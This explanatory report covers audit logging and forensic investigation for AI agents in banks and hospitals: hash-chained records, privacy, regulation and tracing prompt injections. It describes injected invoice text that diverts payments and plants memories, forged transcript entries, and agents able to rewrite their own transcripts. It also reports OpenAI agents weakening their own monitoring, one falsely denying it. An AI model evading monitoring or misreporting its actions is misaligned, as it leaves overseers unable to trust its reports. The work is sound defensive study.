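Many agents save a transcript of each session so that the user can continue it later. The transcript contains the whole conversation, but it may be unreliable as an audit trail because the agent's own software writes it, in files that the agent's tools may be able to edit. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an operating system's audit log, which the system's trusted core writes and ordinary programs can't change.

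In a test of three coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when run in a mode that skips permission checks. Only an unrelated filter on shell commands stopped the third agent, Gemini CLI, from doing the same.

The team also added a forged entry to saved transcripts and resumed the sessions. Each of the three agents loaded the entry as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. Someone who can edit the file could therefore plant an instruction that the transcript would attribute to the user. The tests show what the software permits, not how often agents do it, and an attacker would first need write access to the user's files.

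Li and colleagues call for an append-only log outside the agent, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine work and that one had falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is another reason to keep logs beyond an agent's reach.

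### Tamper-evident logs

Even a log that the agent can't reach may be open to an administrator or an intruder. A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i).$$

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The symbol ‖ means that the two pieces are joined end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. For the invoice, a short chain might have three entries:

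- *e*₁: the agent read the emailed invoice, so *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁).
- *e*₂: the agent requested a payment to the account ending 4471, so *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂).
- *e*₃: the payment service accepted it, so *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃).

Suppose someone later changes *e*₂ to show the account in the supplier register. Recalculating the second hash will then give a value different from the stored *h*₂. To hide the change, the person would also have to replace *h*₂ and *h*₃, which is easy for someone who can rewrite the whole log. The chain protects the log only if a copy of *h*₃ exists somewhere that person can't reach.

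| Change to the log | Visible from the log alone? | Visible with an outside copy of *h*₃? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit *e*₂ and leave the hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit *e*₂ and recalculate *h*₂ and *h*₃ | No | Yes |
| Delete *e*₃ and *h*₃ | No | Yes |
| Never record the payment request | No | No |
| Record a false account number from the start | No | No |

Nian and colleagues rank logs on a four-step scale by how well they resist tampering: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. An outsider can use a signature to check who signed the entries without relying on the operator's system. The signature doesn't show that the entries are true, because a system can also sign false ones.

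### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder combines a detailed record with a hash chain. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent read, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. The proposed and executed actions are recorded separately because a difference between them suggests that the change occurred in the software between the model and the tool.

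The recorder groups entries into batches, of 100 in the main tests. It builds a Merkle tree from each batch by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. To show that one entry belongs to a batch of 100, an operator needs to reveal only about seven other hashes, not the other 99 entries. The recorder chains the batch hashes together and can publish them on a public blockchain, where the operator can't quietly replace them.

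Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial events, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. This chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the batch hashes exposed changes at all ten. Only the published hashes exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the history and shows them to different people.

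The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with a 312-millisecond payment request. The structured fields also made searching easier. In one exercise, a text search of an ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only that one. The comparison somewhat favors the recorder, because the ordinary log was very plain and the researchers chose the questions.

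Most banks and hospitals would not need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that two organisations can agree on an outside timestamping service. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties that have not agreed on anyone to trust. At the prices they assume, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

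### What the chain cannot prove

An intact chain proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the operator stored the latest hash elsewhere, but not that the entries were true. The unofficial Postmark server that copied customers' emails would have returned a normal confirmation for each message, and the chain would have preserved those confirmations.

An intact chain also does not prove that the log is complete. If an agent reaches the payment service by a route that bypasses the recorder, the recorder writes nothing and the chain stays intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. As with stolen tokens, an operator can compare the trail with other systems' logs and look for payments that have no matching record. Missing reads are harder to check for, because not every source records who opened a document.

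Entries are also unreliable once an intruder controls the computer that runs the recorder. A hidden instruction in an invoice does not give an outsider that control, so a recorder on a separate machine will keep writing accurate entries while the agent does what the outsider wants.

### Storage

The records are small, averaging 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, close to the 512 bytes of the Agent Flight Recorder. If the bank's agent does 10,000 runs a day with 20 records each, it produces about 105 megabytes a day, or 38 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card.

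The documents take more space. If each run reads 200 kilobytes of text, the copies come to 2 gigabytes a day. Many agents read the same documents repeatedly, so an operator can store each version once and refer to it by its hash. Screenshots are a bigger problem, because an agent that operates ordinary software by looking at the screen may need one at every step. At half a megabyte each, 20 per run would fill 100 gigabytes a day, or more than 36 terabytes a year. The operator can't retake them later, because the screen will have changed.

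### Patient and customer data in the log

For a hospital, privacy is usually a bigger problem than storage. An agent that reads 40 patient records to prepare a clinic list copies all 40 into the audit trail each time. Within months, the trail may contain a second copy of much of the hospital's patient database. It becomes a target for thieves, and the people who work with it are often security staff with no medical reason to see the contents.

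Data also becomes harder to delete. Li and colleagues found that content an agent had fetched was still in the session transcript after the task in all 15 runs. When they deleted an agent's memory file, the file's text remained in the transcript. A hospital that corrects or erases part of a patient's record therefore has to know where the copies are.

One remedy is to separate the small records from the documents. The Agent Flight Recorder chains only the small records, each of which includes a hash of the full content, and stores the content elsewhere in encrypted form. Security staff can then search times, tool names and hashes without reading about anyone's illness. If they need to see three events out of a thousand, the operator gives them the keys to those three. The keys form a hierarchy:

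$$\text{master key} \rightarrow \text{batch key} \rightarrow \text{event key}.$$

Anyone with a key can calculate the keys below it but not those above or beside it. This scheme works when the operator chooses what to disclose, but a court order for the batch key would expose the whole batch.

The same arrangement allows deletion without breaking the chain. If the hospital destroys the key to an entry, nobody can read the content, but the hash remains and the chain can still be verified. The hospital must also destroy the batch key, because anyone who has it could recreate the entry's key. Before doing so, it must secure the keys to the other entries in another way. Whether destroying keys counts as erasure depends on the applicable privacy law.

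The hospital should also log who opens the trail, and could require a second person's approval before anyone decrypts patient data. Because the trail contains the attacker's text, a language model that reviews it may be vulnerable to the same hidden instructions as the agent was. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using fixed rules for as many checks as possible, and recording the prompt and output whenever a model performs a check.

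### What evidence is lost by recording less

Operators can reduce these costs by recording less or by masking what they record. Each method removes evidence that some investigations need:

| Method | What remains | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Record only payments, exports and similar actions | Full details of those actions | What the agent had read, and when anyone planted a false memory |
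| Record a random 5% of tasks | An estimate of how often something happens | Any particular hijacking, with a probability of 95% |
| Summarise documents | Their general subject | The exact words, including any hidden instruction |
| Store only a document's hash | Proof that a surviving copy is the same | The text, if nobody has kept a copy |
| Mask names and numbers | The order and type of each action | Whose record the agent opened or whose account it paid |
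| Crop screenshots to the part the agent clicked | The button or link | Text elsewhere on the screen that may have steered the agent |
| Delete everything after 30 days | Recent activity | Slow discoveries, such as the Medicare breach after 54 days |

Masking works best on data in fixed fields. Baig and colleagues use database column names to find and mask telephone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth in their tools' output. In a test on 500 records, no full telephone number or email address got through. The method also hides harmless data, such as a hotel's switchboard number, and misses private data in a column with an uninformative name.

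A referral letter is free text, so the patient's history and an attacker's hidden instruction may appear in the same paragraph. Software that removes all the free text protects the patient's privacy but also destroys the evidence of the attack. Encrypting the letter and restricting who can open it protects privacy and keeps the evidence, but it means continuing to hold the data.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which are calculated with a secret key, for the log's own identifiers, such as those of pieces of text. They would keep tool arguments in full, in an encrypted or access-restricted store. An operator could combine the two by putting keyed hashes of account and patient numbers in the small records. The same number always gives the same hash, so an investigator can see that the account in the payment matches the one in the invoice and differs from the one in the register, without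 seeing any of the three. An ordinary hash would be too weak, because a ten-digit patient number has at most ten billion possible values, and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. Keyed hashes show only whether two values are identical, so they wouldn't reveal that the false account number differed from the real one by a single digit.

A bank could keep the small records for every task and full copies of documents only for tasks in which the agent both read something from outside and took a consequential action. This would preserve the evidence in the invoice case while using far less storage. But it would miss a planted memory if the agent saved it during a task that ended without a payment or an export, so the bank would have to count every write to memory as a consequential action. Shah and Kathrotia add that as long as the agent keeps a memory, which may be years, the operator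 has to keep the conversation it came from.

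## Do any laws or standards prescribe such an audit trail?

Banks and hospitals in the United States and the European Union must log activity on their systems, including activity by AI agents. But none of the main rules explicitly requires them to record the text that influenced an agent, so a bank can comply with all of these rules and still be unable to show whether a hidden instruction in an invoice redirected a payment.

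Laws and sector rules mostly require operators to keep logs, and such a requirement may leave the contents to the operator. A specification of contents also lists the fields in each entry, such as the user's name and the time. A common format gives those fields the same names and identifiers in every system, so an investigator can join the agent's log to the payment service's log. Engineering groups write the common formats, and operators use them by choice.

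| Rule | Who must comply | How long to keep records | Does it require the text that influenced an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Six years for required documentation, which may not include raw logs | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers | Three years for business communications | Only if it arrived as a business communication, such as an email |
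| FINRA Rules 3110 and 4511 | US securities brokers | Six years if no other rule sets a period | No |
| PCI DSS | Organisations that handle payment cards | 12 months | No |
| DORA | EU banks, insurers and other financial firms | The firm decides, according to risk | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | At least six months | Not explicitly, except for some biometric searches |

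### Hospitals and the HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health information, requires audit controls, which are mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient information. It also requires hospitals to regularly review audit logs, access reports and similar records, and to give each user a unique name or number for tracking.

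This wording covers an agent that reads patient records, but the rule does not define "activity". In the earlier example, text in patient A's referral letter caused a clinic's agent to open patient B's medication history. A log entry showing that the agent opened B's history would ordinarily satisfy the rule. The clinic probably also has the letter in A's medical record, but the rule does not require it to record that the agent read the letter before opening B's history.

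The rule arguably requires more already. Hospitals must analyse the risks to patient information and reduce them to a reasonable level, and a hospital that lists hidden instructions among its risks would struggle to defend logs that cannot reveal them. But this depends on what a regulator considers reasonable, and auditors have no list of log fields to check.

The US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a major revision in January 2025. It would require hospitals to monitor and record activity in real time, including when patient information is accessed, copied or transmitted. The department later gave May 2026 as its target for a final rule. Organisations would have 240 days from publication to comply, so a rule published on that schedule would not bind hospitals before late December 2026. Real-time records could help hospitals detect a mass export sooner, but an entry showing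 that information was accessed would not include the reason.

### Securities brokers

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 comes closest to requiring a record of an outsider's words. Brokers must keep the communications they send and receive that relate to their business, including an email from a supposed client that steers a broker's AI agent. The rule does not generally cover web pages, tool descriptions or an agent's stored notes, and the email archive need not show which agent read a message or when.

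The same rule uses "audit trail" in a different sense. A broker may store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible. That log is the audit trail, and it shows what happened to a record after it was created. Like a hash chain, it can preserve a payment record perfectly without explaining the payment.

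FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, requires a supervisory system that includes review of correspondence (Rule 3110) and sets a default retention period for records that have no other (Rule 4511). In June 2024, FINRA reminded brokers that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it made more specific suggestions, including that firms store prompt and output logs and track which model version they used. An agent's prompt includes everything the agent has read in the current task, so a firm that stored complete prompts would also store any attacker's text the agent had read. But these suggestions aren't binding, and a firm could store only what its employees type.

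Commercial products can make this gap easy to miss. *Control 1.21*, part of a practitioner's guide to governing Microsoft agents in financial firms, notes that Microsoft's standard audit record for Copilot omits the full text of the prompt. The record shows who used which agent, when, in which conversation and whether the agent accessed sensitive data. A firm that wants the full text has to capture it with other tools.

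The guide is more reliable on products than on law. It gives six years as the typical retention period for communications under Rule 17a-4, but the SEC's period is three. It also cites a 2026 bulletin on model risk as a reason to monitor agents, but a later framework from the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, states that the bulletin's principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic.

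### Payment cards

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, binds companies through their contracts with banks and card networks. Its list of required log fields is the most specific among these rules. Each entry must show the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded, where it originated, and which data, system or service it affected. Companies must review important logs every day, protect them from changes and keep the latest three months immediately available.

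In practice, companies fill in "where it originated" with a network address or the name of a system, so it doesn't supply the missing source field, although it sounds similar. For the cleaning company's diverted payment, a compliant entry could give the agent's own server as the origin.

The standard also limits what companies can record. They may not keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised a payment, and they must make stored card numbers unreadable. If a customer types both into a chat, storing the agent's full prompt could break the standard. The company would have to remove the security code, and remove or encrypt the card number, before storing the rest.

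### DORA in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to detect anomalous activity promptly and to record all technology-related incidents. A supplementary regulation requires them to log events that include access, changes to systems, system operations and network traffic. Firms must also protect the logs from tampering, synchronise their clocks and detect failures of the logging system itself. Detecting those failures matters for agents that keep running when logging stops, as they do under AgentTrace.

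DORA lets the firm choose the level of detail in the log, but that level must suit the log's purpose. The payment agent's actions are system operations, so they belong in the log. The invoice's text fits none of the named categories. As with HIPAA, a regulator could argue that a log without the text does not serve the purpose of detecting anomalies, but the regulation does not settle the point.

### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

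For US banks, the most relevant recent document is the framework for examiners that the OCC issued on 4 November 2026. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies and does not indicate how capable they are.

In June, Stanley (2026) wrote in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators had held back because they considered generative AI too fast-moving for definitive guidance, but that banks still had to face its risks. The OCC later responded with a "living document" with 16 components, including documentation and auditability. The document ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model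 that only drafts internal text.

Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards. Several of its components would still help with detection. Under the framework, a bank may document what an agent should do, who may invoke it and which actions it can take. This resembles the written profile that some detectors use in place of a learned baseline. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and data governance may extend to prompts and logs.

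Its practical effect therefore depends on examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to formally criticise banks. If those policies remain, an examiner who finds an agent's logs inadequate may have less power to make the bank improve them.

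### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Banks may keep these logs with the records they already hold under financial law.

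A provider could reasonably conclude that a letter containing hidden instructions is relevant to identifying a risk, but the Act does not explicitly require ordinary high-risk systems to log inputs. It does so only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A technical standard on AI logging, such as ISO/IEC 24970, could specify what other high-risk systems should log.

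Many agents in banks and hospitals fall outside the high-risk rules altogether:

- In finance, the rules cover systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals or set prices for their life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt, and an agent that pays suppliers is not on the list.
- In medicine, they cover AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, triage of emergency patients, and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for health services. An agent that books appointments or prepares clinic lists would usually be outside them.

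The clinic agent in the TraceAegis test sends patients to a department based on their symptoms. It is harder to classify because it might count as a medical device if its output guides diagnosis or treatment.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 Parliament and the Council both backed moving the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. On that timetable, no bank or hospital yet has a logging duty under the Act.

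The six-month minimum would easily have covered the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, but it would barely have covered the five months of the Salesloft Drift intrusion.

### Why logs need a shared identifier

When an agent pays an invoice, its host writes one log and the payment service writes another. An investigator who wants to match the entries can compare their times, but this is unreliable if several agents share an account. If the two clocks may differ by up to *Δ* seconds in either direction and the account makes *λ* calls a second, then the expected number of calls that could match a given entry is about

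$$2\Delta\lambda.$$

If recorded times can differ by up to two seconds either way, then at five calls a second about 20 calls could be the match. A shared identifier reduces this to one. The web standard Trace Context defines such an identifier, which each program passes to the next with its request.

The Model Context Protocol can carry this identifier in a message's metadata, and its specification advises clients to log tool use for audits. Only the host has the conversation, so a hospital that wants to join the logs of its host and its record server must make sure both systems store the identifier.

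### Testing OpenTelemetry on the invoice

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing. Its conventions for generative AI name the fields for model calls, agent runs and tool calls. Each of these steps becomes a "span", an entry with a start time, an end time and a link to the step that started it. The conventions have "development" status, so fields can still change between versions.

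The conventions treat text as optional. Software should leave out the prompt, the model's output and the contents of tool calls unless the operator turns them on, mainly because they may be private or very long. For the cleaning company's invoice, this setting decides what an investigator can learn:

| Step | Default record | Record with content turned on |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk gives the agent a task | Name of the agent, time, trace identifier | Also the clerk's request |
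| The agent fetches the invoice | Name of the tool, time taken | Also the text of the invoice |
| The model composes the payment | Name of the model, amount of text processed | Also the full prompt and output |
| The agent calls the payment tool | Name of the tool, time taken | Also the account number and amount |
| **Source of the account number** | **No field** | **No field** |

By default, the format does not record what the agent read before it acted. An investigator can see that the agent called a tool for fetching invoices, but not what the invoice contained. With content recording turned on, the investigator can read the whole invoice and see that the payment used the account number in it.

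Even this record shows only that the model received the invoice. If the register and the invoice contained the same number, the trace would not show which one the agent used. A planted memory is even harder to follow, because the text that created it belongs to an earlier task with a different trace identifier. Such gaps may partly explain why OpenTelemetry logs did so poorly in Shah and Kathrotia's test.

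Many companies also store only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find slow software but will usually leave out the trace that records the diverted payment.

### Other formats

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is for security teams whose products log the same thing under different names. It defines common types of event, such as a login or a call to a service, and common fields for the account, the device and the affected resource. It also has an identifier field for linking related events. This makes OCSF useful for joining an agent's calls to the bank's other logs. Recent versions have added fields for AI operations, but an operator would still need a separate store for the documents.

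Several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, deal with agents. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. One draft on agent authentication lists the minimum contents of an audit record: the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision to permit it and an identifier for linking records. Such a record could be used to answer most questions about authority, but it would not preserve the referral letter or the invoice. Another draft proposes a hash-chained log format for agents.

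The finance industry's guidance is more ambitious. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, from FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for financial firms, sets out tiers of logging. In the second, the agent records its reasoning before each tool call. The third, meant for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems, adds cryptographic protection and complete contextual information, which the guidance describes as customer, business, risk and time. A bank adopting it should take "complete" to include the documents the agent read. The bank should also give less weight to the recorded reasoning, since FINOS concedes that some model providers hide part of it.

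### NIST's work since January 2026

In a January 2026 request for information, NIST asked how operators could detect security incidents after deployment and monitor the places where agents act. It included both questions on a short list for respondents with little time. It also asked whether legal or privacy obstacles hinder monitoring, a concern for any hospital whose audit trail would duplicate its patient records.

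NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in the same period to support industry-led standards and open protocols. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes two related projects. One was a series of listening sessions in April on obstacles to AI adoption in finance, health care and education. The other is a concept paper on how software and agents should prove their identity and receive permissions, which may lead to a working demonstration. Giving each agent a separate identity would solve the problem of logs that record only a shared account.

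The identity work has continued with blog posts, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, neither of which is a standard.

NIST's planned "control overlays" are the project most likely to specify what logs should contain. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, already requires audit records to show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. An overlay for agents could state that the "source" of a payment includes the document that supplied the account number. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, overlays for single agents and for groups of agents are still proposals. The only outline available for download covers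 predictive AI, such as models that score loan applications.

Three broader documents have followed:

- In October, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents.
- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments due by 18 December. It should give later standards a shared vocabulary.
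- On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework for public comment.

The practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, and collecting and retaining evidence. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though the document says they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It focuses on "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. According to a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not treated as the primary cause of such an incident.

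That definition would cover the Medicare breach but not the diverted invoice payment. A hijacking also doesn't fit easily into the older US government definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers harm done "without lawful authority", because the agent's account had authority even though the outsider did not. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a digest of responses to NIST, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both said existing incident definitions do not suit an authorised agent that causes harm. An operator that sorts its incidents by these definitions could have no category for a hijacked agent.

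### The case for voluntary guidance

Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than 930 organisations and individuals answered NIST's request. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, asked for voluntary guidance that does not favour any technology. They argue that banks could then adapt the guidance to the risk of each use, and that it would help banks meet their existing legal obligations without dictating how.

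TechNet, a technology industry group, also argues that if rules fix today's methods before anyone knows which work best, companies may have to keep using poor ones. It prefers the approach regulators took in aviation, where standards specified results and left the design to the manufacturer. The argument has some merit for logging, because a rule written in 2024 might well have required agents to log their reasoning, which has since turned out to be doubtful evidence.

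The banks' position allows some uniformity. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) describes their proposal for a "nutrition label", a standard set of information that companies would use to check one another's agents, with more detail for riskier ones. A label that stated whether an agent's supplier records full tool results would help a hospital choose between products.

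### The case for uniform or binding records

The main opposing argument is that voluntary practice has not yet produced comparable records. Wallsten and Lam found that several respondents, including the research centre CSET and the software company Splunk, consider logging standards for agents underdeveloped. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures and certifies AI agents, made a related request to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company wants financial institutions to classify incidents by a common minimum scheme, starting with whether the fault lay in the model, the data, the configuration, a tool or an identity. It also proposes measuring how long it takes to detect and reverse an agent's mistakes.

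Insurers need comparable data because they cannot price a risk that every bank counts differently. Regulators and customers also lack comparable data. Security vendors, for example, report incompatible incident totals.

Operators' incentives are another reason for a binding rule. A thorough audit trail costs money, creates privacy risks and may prove that the operator was at fault. If an agent sends a patient's history to a stranger and no record shows it, the patient is harmed and the hospital may never find out. A hospital that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to record too little. The banks' argument about flexibility does not address this problem, though the problem is smaller for diverted payments, where the bank or its supplier loses money and wants to know why.

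Wallsten and Lam doubt that voluntary and binding standards are sharply distinct. They argue that courts may treat a NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, government buyers may require it, and insurers may make it a condition of cover. They think this could harm competition, because a standard built around one company's design would favour that company, and compliance costs weigh most on small firms. The eventual NIST overlay could therefore matter a great deal to operators, even though NIST is not a regulator.

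The bank associations' two demands are also separable, because a rule can be neutral about technology and still be binding, as the card industry's list of log fields is. Regulators could require an operator to show what the agent had read before any consequential action and on whose authority it acted, and leave the format and storage to the operator. An examiner could check compliance without reading a technical specification, by picking ten of an agent's payments at random and asking the bank for the documents each was based on. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes advice to US federal agencies that starts from a similar question, whether they can use their logs when an attack comes.

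## After an alarm, how do investigators establish what happened and limit the damage?

On the morning of 1 July, staff at the bank compare the previous day's supplier payments with the supplier register. They find that the agent paid the cleaning company's June invoice, for €18,400, to an account ending 4471, which is not the one in the register.

As in the earlier versions of this invented case, hidden text in the emailed invoice diverted the payment. This time it also included an instruction to save the false account number in the agent's memory as the company's new one. The investigators don't know this yet, and the payment could be the result of a hijacking, a mistake or a genuine change of account that nobody entered in the register.

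Someone should phone the receiving bank at once and ask it to freeze the money. The request doesn't depend on how the payment came about, and the money becomes harder to recover with every hour.

### Preserving the records

If staff shut the agent down and wiped its memory, they would destroy some of the best evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, advises making forensic copies before containment and documenting each containment step. It also warns that a model may give different outputs for the same prompt, so a rerun can't replace a copy of the original output. The bank can pause the agent immediately, as long as the pause deletes nothing.

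Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators know what to copy first. For the bank, the main items are:

| Evidence | Can the bank still get it the next morning? |
|---|---|
| Working memory of the chips that ran the model | No |
| Context window at the time of the payment | Only if the host logged it |
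| Logs and traces | Yes, until their deletion date |
| Stored documents and the agent's notes | Yes, but they change as the agent works |
| The model's weights and training data | Only from the model's supplier |

In a hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial firm's agent makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's supplier traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, which the firm could not have examined. The regulator sees only the outputs, and later learns that the supplier has updated the model. The firm, the supplier and the regulator can therefore reach different conclusions about the same event.

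Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and stored documents that produced it. No standard method for this exists yet, so the bank should ask its supplier on the first day which version handled the task and whether the supplier can keep that version available. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their process on real investigations.

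### Confirming the action

The investigators first check whether the agent made the payment. The payment service's record, P-48213, matches step 6 of task 7731 in the host's trace, so this was not a thief using a copied token. The clerk confirms the request. The bank then calls the cleaning company at the phone number in the register, rather than the one on the invoice, and learns that the company's account has not changed.

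That rules out a genuine change of account. Investigators have to work back through what the agent had read to find out why it used the wrong number.

### How AgentTracer works back to the source

Task 7731 has few steps, so a person could read the whole trace. Investigation is harder when hidden text causes several actions in the middle of legitimate work. In an example from *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository. Text on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, read emails, verify an account and clear its working memory. The call that clears the memory has no arguments, so a method that follows data from call to call can't connect it to the others.

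AgentTracer starts from one tool call that someone has already identified as suspicious. It then works in four steps:

1. **Selecting the log segment.** It takes the part of the log between the suspicious call and the user request before it.
2. **Linking the calls.** A language model reads the agent's written reasoning and extracts what each decision relied on, what the agent meant to do and what it expected to produce. If the download page prompted the decision to clear the memory, AgentTracer links the two even though no data passed between them.
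3. **Comparing calls with the user's intent.** It breaks the request into authorised steps and uses a set of general rules to add whatever those steps normally require. For example, sending a file usually requires finding and reading it first.
4. **Tracing backwards.** From the suspicious call, it follows the chain of unauthorised decisions to its start. If the chain starts at outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection and the log line where the content entered. Otherwise, it doesn't attribute the action to an injection, since the agent may simply have made a mistake.

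The third step checks the action *A*, the target *T* and any constraint *C*, such as an amount or a required confirmation. A decision *r* counts as unauthorised if it violates at least one check for every authorised step *f*:

$$\forall f\;\exists d\in\{A,T,C\}:\; P_d(r,f)=\text{violated}.$$

This rule could miss the payment in the bank's case. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer allows the payee and the amount to come from that file. The clerk asked the agent to pay an invoice, so AgentTracer might accept the account number in it and not flag the payment. It would be more likely to flag the saved note, because the clerk had not asked the agent to remember anything. To catch the payment too, the bank would have to add a rule that account numbers come only from the supplier register.

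### How accurate is AgentTracer?

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 300 successful attacks from each of two public collections. They mixed the attack logs with five months of ordinary logs, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls.

| | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised as injections | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Correct log line for the injected text | 93.3% | 95.0% |
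| Share of the attacker's calls recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Share of recovered calls that belonged to the attack | 91.1% | 96.0% |

In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the right log line in 94% of cases, compared with 76% for the best of seven alternatives. Two of the alternatives, general-purpose agents that read the logs directly, found it in about 70%. The comparison somewhat favors AgentTracer, because it receives the suspicious call at the start and can ignore most of the ordinary logs.

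The reconstructions omitted roughly one in ten of the attacker's calls. Even one missing call can matter a great deal for containment if the attacker used it to plant a memory or register a key.

The tests also don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly identify an innocent document as the source of an injection. In 100 harmless runs, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate decisions (3.5%) as unauthorised. Yao and colleagues expect few of these errors to matter, because AgentTracer reports an injection only if a chain of such decisions leads back to outside content. But they did not run the backward trace on the harmless logs. This requirement may filter out fewer errors for an agent that pays invoices, because it bases nearly everything it does on outside documents.

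AgentTracer assumes attackers can't change the logs, so investigators should first verify the hash chain if there is one. AgentTracer also needs the agent's written reasoning, which some suppliers hide and which may not show the real cause of an action. When Yao and colleagues linked calls only by time order, accuracy in finding the log line fell from 91% to 74%.

### Tracing an attack to a line of code

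The bank also needs to know where the hidden text entered its software, so that developers can add a check there. Agent logs usually record activities such as "searched the knowledge base", but not the functions that carried them out. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool that links the logged activities to those functions.

In one example, a poisoned document in the knowledge base of GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that writes research summaries, led to a false summary. The program had 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content, and the log was enough to rule out only 377 of them. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

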